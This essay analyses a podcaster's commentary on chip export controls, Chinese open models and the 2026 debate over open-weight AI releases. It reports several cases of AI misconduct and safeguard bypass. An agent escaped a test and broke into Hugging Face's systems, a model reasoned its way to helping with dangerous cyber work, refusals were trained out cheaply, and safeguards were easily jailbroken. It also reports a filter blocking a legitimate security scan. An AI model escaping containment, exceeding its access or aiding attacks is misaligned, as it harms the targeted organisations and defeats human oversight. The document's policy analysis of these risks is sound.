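China also wanted its own chips long before 2022. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, set targets for domestic production. Whittemore quoted Huawei's deputy chairman, Eric Xu, who said the company would never have done "something like this" if the United States had not forced it into a corner. Xu had unveiled Huawei's own AI chips in 2018, four years before the AI chip controls, but TSMC manufactured them. American pressure seems to have affected how Huawei gets its chips made more than its decision to design them.

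Whittemore is probably right that the strategy of dependence is gone, though the reason seems more political than technical. If Chinese chips are worse until 2030, many Chinese companies would presumably still like to buy Nvidia's, but the Chinese government does not want them to. When the US government let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Whittemore cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told China's largest AI users that anyone who resisted domestic chips was a traitor.

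Whittemore did not conclude that the restrictions were right or wrong. The suggestion that the controls "may have backfired" appears in an automatic summary above a transcript of the episode, but he did not say so in his discussion of chips.

### Open models as soft power

With soft power, a country gains influence because others choose to use what it offers, which is the opposite of how export controls work. Whittemore applied the idea to AI in February 2025 in *Why Open Source AI is the New Soft Power*, where he discussed two opinion articles about DeepSeek and geopolitics.

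The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote the first piece for The New York Times, and The Salt Lake Tribune also ran it as *The dangerous A.I. nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for* (2025). Tufekci argued that the United States could never have contained AI. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons by watching a few specialists and controlling enriched uranium, but some AI models fit on a USB stick and anyone can copy them. Tufekci thought the important threshold was "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence", AI that is cheap and useful for many purposes, and that DeepSeek had shown the world had reached it. Tufekci said the government should stop trying to restore American dominance and instead prepare, for example by strengthening computer networks against attack.

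This is persuasive about finished models, since the weights of a small one fit on a USB stick. It does not answer Amodei, who was arguing about the chips needed to train the next model and to run it in data centres that serve millions of people.

Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote the second article, *While China shares AI beyond the Great Firewall*, for The Hill. He had led public policy at Stability AI, a company known for its open image models. The article attacked a bill in Congress that appeared to forbid Americans even to download Chinese AI technology. Brooks thought such laws would stifle American open models and leave the world relying on Chinese ones. Brooks (2025) wanted the United States to make sure that powerful models "remain openly available".

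Brooks and Michelle Fang of the chip company Cerebras had made this case more fully a few weeks earlier in *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy*, published in The Hill. They argued that if the best open models are Chinese, businesses and governments abroad will build on them and inherit whatever political censorship the models contain. They considered this a more pressing threat than a Chinese lab catching up with OpenAI.

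Whittemore's main addition seems to be the term "soft power". Tufekci's column does not mention it, and Brooks wrote of reliance. In January Whittemore paired a supporter of controls with a sceptic, but in February he chose two writers who opposed containment. This could mean that his views had changed, or only that R1 had changed what people were writing.

Whittemore returned to the subject that month in *The Push for America to Open Source AI*. According to the episode's description, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argued that America's edge in AI may depend on its support for open development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested the company might need a new approach. Altman had written on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the top priority. The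 description ends with an unanswered question about whether closed AI is coming to an end.

Altman did follow through. OpenAI had announced plans for an open-weight model by May 2025, when the podcast *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (Frazier, Brooks and Patja, 2025) came out. In August the company released two, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019, but kept its best models closed.

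### Whether Chinese models have brought influence

Chinese open models have spread. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers at 15.8%. *China's Overlooked AI Strategy* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2025) described R1 and Kimi K2 as a challenge to American dominance that was reshaping international influence. Best Practice AI's *China Surpasses US in AI Token Consumption* (2026) reported that by March 2026 models from DeepSeek and the Chinese company MiniMax had passed their American rivals in total tokens used. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, also concluded that China leads in open-source AI.

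These numbers measure different things, and none measures influence directly. One developer may download a model many times and never use it. Best Practice AI attributed the rise in tokens to agents, programs that carry out long tasks and process far more text than a chatbot does. A few heavy users of cheap models can therefore account for more tokens than many people who ask short questions.

Products built on Chinese models are better evidence. Whittemore said in July 2026 that Kimi was among the Chinese models most popular with Western users, and that companies adapting open models tend to start with it. His example was Composer 2.5, from the American coding company Cursor. Just Security described this process in 2026, writing that most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build a leading model, so they adapt an open one, and the country supplying it collects commercial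 returns.

But a company that has downloaded Kimi can keep using it whatever Moonshot does, and Cursor's customers may never learn where Composer came from. A Chinese lab's influence over such users comes mostly from their wanting its next model, and they can switch to another lab's model if it is better. There is even less evidence of political attraction. Early in 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek's app over privacy and Australia banned it from government devices, and by July 2026 officials in Washington were hinting at a ban on Chinese open models. The evidence supports Brooks's claim about reliance better than it supports Whittemore's phrase.

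The chip controls may have helped these models spread, because a lab without enough chips to serve foreign customers can still reach them by publishing its models' weights. If so, the controls partly caused both American worries, Chinese chips and free Chinese models. But Chinese labs also had other reasons to publish, such as attracting attention and recruits.

The Chinese government may not want Chinese companies to keep giving their models away. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cited reports that Beijing was considering tighter limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Moonshot still published K3's weights thirteen days after that article. If Beijing imposes such limits, foreign developers will keep the models they have already downloaded but will need another supplier for new ones.

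## Whether powerful models should be released openly

Whittemore discussed the safety of releasing models openly in July 2023, soon after Meta released Llama 2, in an episode called "Is Open Source AI Dangerous?" Critics feared that Meta was giving criminals and hostile states a tool that nobody could take back. The computer scientist Wendy Hall compared open release to handing out a template for a nuclear bomb. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, replied that such warnings were about models that did not yet exist, and that the ones Meta was releasing were in many ways "quite stupid". Meta also argued that outside developers could test a published model and help fix its faults. The episode's title is a question, so it does not show Whittemore's own view.

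### The argument for danger and the replies to it

The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Models will become capable enough to help people do grave harm, such as breaking into hospitals' computers or making a biological weapon.
2. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
3. The developer cannot take a release back.
4. Defenders may not be able to prevent the harm as fast as attackers can cause it.

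Clegg disputed only the claim about capability. He was right about Llama 2, but his argument no longer holds for hacking. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM 5.2 about as good at cyber tasks in June 2026 as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open model trailed the best closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months. Its estimate for open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months.

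Clegg is partly right, because people have raised this alarm too early before. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. According to a summary on 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, saw the 2026 worries about open models as part of the same pattern.

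Safeguards are easier to remove from an open model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and companies with closed models also run filters on their servers. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters and train the refusals away. Researchers at Palisade Research trained them out of Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200. The usual reply is that closed models' safeguards fail too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that users had got past their safeguards. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks. The case supports the reply, but it also shows the advantage of a closed model, because Anthropic could switch its models off.

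Few people dispute that a release is permanent, but they disagree about how much this matters. Lambert argued that weights are of limited use without the computing power and software to run them. His point applies well to K3, which by one estimate needs 15 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It applies less well to Z.ai's next model, GLM 5.3, which has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would fit on two chips by the same arithmetic.

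Another answer is that closed labs usually reach a dangerous ability first, which gives defenders time to prepare, but only until open models catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

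Whether defence can keep up probably depends on the kind of attack. In software, a defender has to find every flaw because an attacker needs only one. But a software company can run the same model on its own code before attackers see it, and one patch protects everyone who installs it. Defence looks harder in biology. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Someone could therefore, without contradiction, favour publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws but oppose publishing one that is good at virology.

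### From GLM 5.2 to talk of a ban

Whittemore recounted the 2026 dispute in his 28 July episode. It began with GLM 5.2, released on 16 June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found that it matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Forbes went further with a headline saying that "the bad guys" now had a model as powerful as Mythos. CAISI's comparison with Opus 4.6 contradicts this. Rumours of an executive order against Chinese open models followed.

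K3 came out a month later with few visible safeguards. In his episode on it, Whittemore read out a post by Tyler John, who found its protections against biological misuse weaker than Fable's. Another tester showed K3's written reasoning, which included both a remark that the user seemed to be doing dangerous cyber work and a decision to help. Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote that turning K3 into a malicious coding agent would be "trivial", while the AI commentator Theo Jaffe predicted that its release would cause no widespread chaos. These were anecdotes and opinions, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick soon posted results showing K3 well behind American models on cyber tests. Whittemore thought the results helped Lutnick's case for competing with Chinese labs instead of restricting them.

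Other officials talked mostly about copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the government supported open source, but that Chinese companies running covert, large-scale distillation could be sanctioned or put on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed companies without a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes milder options officials were considering, such as limits on government purchases and security warnings. Sanctions over distillation would punish a lab for how it made a model, but would do little about what a criminal could do with a copy.

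The first organised objection came from the Little Tech Association, a start-up group whose best-known member is the investment firm Y Combinator. It warned of a "mass extinction event" for American start-ups, many of which build on Chinese models. Whittemore doubted that the group had enough political influence to stop a ban.

### The open letter and Anthropic's refusal

Larger companies joined in on Friday 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first 25 signatories. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) confirmed that Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed over the weekend. Whittemore said OpenAI joined only after "a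 ton of pushback", although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had welcomed the letter immediately. The list had grown to 235 companies by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Microsoft later counted more than 270, but Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to detect and rehearse attacks. They also warned that dependence on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". If one is breached or goes wrong, many customers suffer at once, and outsiders may be unable to see why. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

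An incident that month gave them a good example. An agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, taking 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Closed models failed to help Hugging Face respond, so it turned to GLM 5.2. AI researcher Andrew Ng recounts this in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. He had a similar experience when Fable 5's safeguards flagged his team's request for a security scan. A filter cannot easily distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one. Labs can reduce this problem by registering trusted defenders and giving them fewer restrictions, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their strongest cyber models, but a company in the middle of an attack may not have registered. The agent that attacked Hugging Face also ran on a closed lab's model, so keeping the weights secret did not prevent this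 attack.

Amodei had told Bloomberg in June he was worried about "Mythos class cyber abilities available for anyone to download". His written reply to the letter appeared on 27 July, after Whittemore had recorded his 28 July episode. Amodei wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals. He agreed with the signatories that open models widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed that wide access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

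If a closed lab's model fails a test, the lab can add filters and try again. An open lab cannot rely on filters, because users will remove them, so a strict test could stop it from publishing the model at all. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had made a similar point in a post that Whittemore read out. He predicted that Anthropic would call for limits on models' power and on removable guardrails, with the same net effect as a ban. This is a fair objection to calling the tests neutral, but not to the tests themselves, whose purpose is to stop the release of a model that really would help someone start a pandemic. Amodei thought that new training methods might make open models safer, and that the tests would have to cover China too.

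Each side accused the other of arguing from self-interest, and both accusations had some basis. Nvidia and Microsoft, which led the coalition according to Fortune (2026), sell chips and cloud computing that companies use to run open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free models undercut it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as alone in defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also depend on. Google and OpenAI gave up little by signing the letter, because it did not commit them to publish anything. Whittemore read out a post by one investor who thought the signatories were simply losing to OpenAI and Anthropic and were scared. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, suggested that they feared the government more, because a ban on Chinese models would entrench the two leaders before American open models could catch up. These interests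 explain why the companies spoke up, but they do not show whether openness favours attackers or defenders.

### What the government did next

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its plan for testing new models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reported that submission was voluntary and that the plan covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Open-weight American models were exempt for now, though the government might include them if they improved enough. The argument about irreversible release would suggest the reverse, because a company can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. The exemption may have made sense in practice, because the most capable open models were Chinese.

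The government did little to support open models either. On 20 August, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that it had left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Eight days later, Hess (2026) wrote in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models, and that plans for a public-private body to supervise releases had reportedly stalled.

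### The evidence from GLM 5.3

Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 in mid-August and held back its weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gave the company's results, and Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gave figures from Anthropic's September report.

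| Test | GLM 5.3 | Anthropic's model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on real flaws | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
| Working attacks in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |

GLM 5.3 was well behind Anthropic's newer model at building attacks but close to the one Anthropic had restricted in April. A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM 5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

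These results make it hard to argue that open models are too weak to be dangerous, at least for hacking. They do not show that attackers gain more than defenders, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that defenders benefit too. Z.ai listed 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects. Lambert wrote on 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM 5.3. That absence of public attribution counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence of safety, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its maker.

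OpenAI's position became less clear. On 17 August, about three weeks after the company signed the letter, its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with near-state-of-the-art cyber skills.

### The voices in the 28 July episode

In the main story of the 28 July episode, Whittemore quoted 27 people and companies, not counting the letter itself, the Forbes headline and people he only paraphrased. They divide roughly as follows.

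| Position | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| For open models, or against those who would limit them | 16 | Huang, Pichai, Nadella, Zuckerberg, Musk, Altman, Palantir, Sacks, Lambert and seven others |
| For limits, or against the letter | 4 | Bessent, Amodei, Anthropic's Julian Schrittwieser and an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon |
| On motives, tactics or reputations | 7 | Hou, the academic Ethan Mollick and five others |

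Of the 20 who took a side, 80% favoured open models. The industry was similarly lopsided, with nearly all of it having signed the letter and one large lab having refused, so the imbalance is not clear evidence of bias. Whittemore also included some praise of Anthropic, which three of the 27 admired for standing by its principles. Roon challenged the majority most directly, writing that nobody could consistently expect AGI and support open source.

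Whittemore's own remarks were fewer and more guarded. He mocked the Forbes headline, saying he hoped listeners would "unsubscribe as soon as humanly possible" if he ever published one like it. He said anyone who had used GLM 5.2 knew it was not as powerful as Mythos. He noted that the signatories all had "a vested interest" in keeping the government from shutting down open source, and called their defence of distillation "perhaps controversial".

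Whittemore said Anthropic's refusal "shouldn't be surprising" given its views, and correctly guessed that it would not change its mind. When Schrittwieser joked about looking forward to Microsoft open-sourcing Windows, Whittemore remarked that a company admired for its principles might not want snarky employees. He was less careful when he said, without offering evidence, that "most assume" Anthropic was privately lobbying for a ban, though he reported Amodei's denial in the next episode.

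Whittemore ended without choosing a side. He told listeners they would have plenty of room to make their opinions known, "wherever you fall in this debate".

### Where he was more explicit

He had sounded warmer towards open models at the end of the K3 episode on 17 July. For people frustrated by the guardrails on Fable and GPT, he said, "this seems like a good moment to go play", and he planned to spend some of his weekend doing so. He was speaking as a user enthusiastic about a less restricted model, and did not say there whether Moonshot should have published the weights. The transcript also contains a call for "international cooperation on model vetting", but it comes straight after a post by Mollick, and it is unclear from the text whether he or Mollick said it.

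Whittemore spoke at much greater length in his own voice on 29 July, in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). More than 1,100 employees of AI labs, along with Amodei, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Whittemore explained the reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma in which each lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab that slows alone falls behind without making anyone safer.

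He thought the signatories were naive about who would be in charge. American AI policy, he said, was being made by a handful of officials and "whatever mood seems to strike the President at any given moment". He warned, "Once power is handed to the government, it does not come back." But he conceded that this might be a risk worth taking, since only governments could arrange the international coordination needed. He thought the signatories were really asking Washington to deal with China, and should have said so.

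He did not apply this to open weights, but it bears on them because mandatory testing requires someone to decide which models pass, and a person who distrusts whoever is likely to decide has a reason to prefer open release. Early in the episode he read a post by the programmer Harrison Kinsley, who called concentrated control over AI the real danger, and asked listeners to keep the thought in mind. The AI Daily Brief's newsletter for the episode makes the same claim with no attribution in the heading. It also says in its own voice that GLM 5.2's help to Hugging Face counted against Amodei's doubts about defenders, a criticism Whittemore had attributed to someone else on air. Someone who read only the newsletter would think Whittemore supported open models more firmly than he did on air.

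Whittemore's most general statement about safety that day was optimistic. He had long objected to warnings that humanity would wake up one day having lost control, because he expected alarming events to make people act before then. He cited the attention that Mythos drew in Washington, and said the fierce argument over the new statement showed that "we are not sleepwalking". This is hard to reconcile with his scorn for the alarm over GLM 5.2, because if loud public worry makes the worst outcomes less likely, some of the exaggerated headlines he mocked may have helped.
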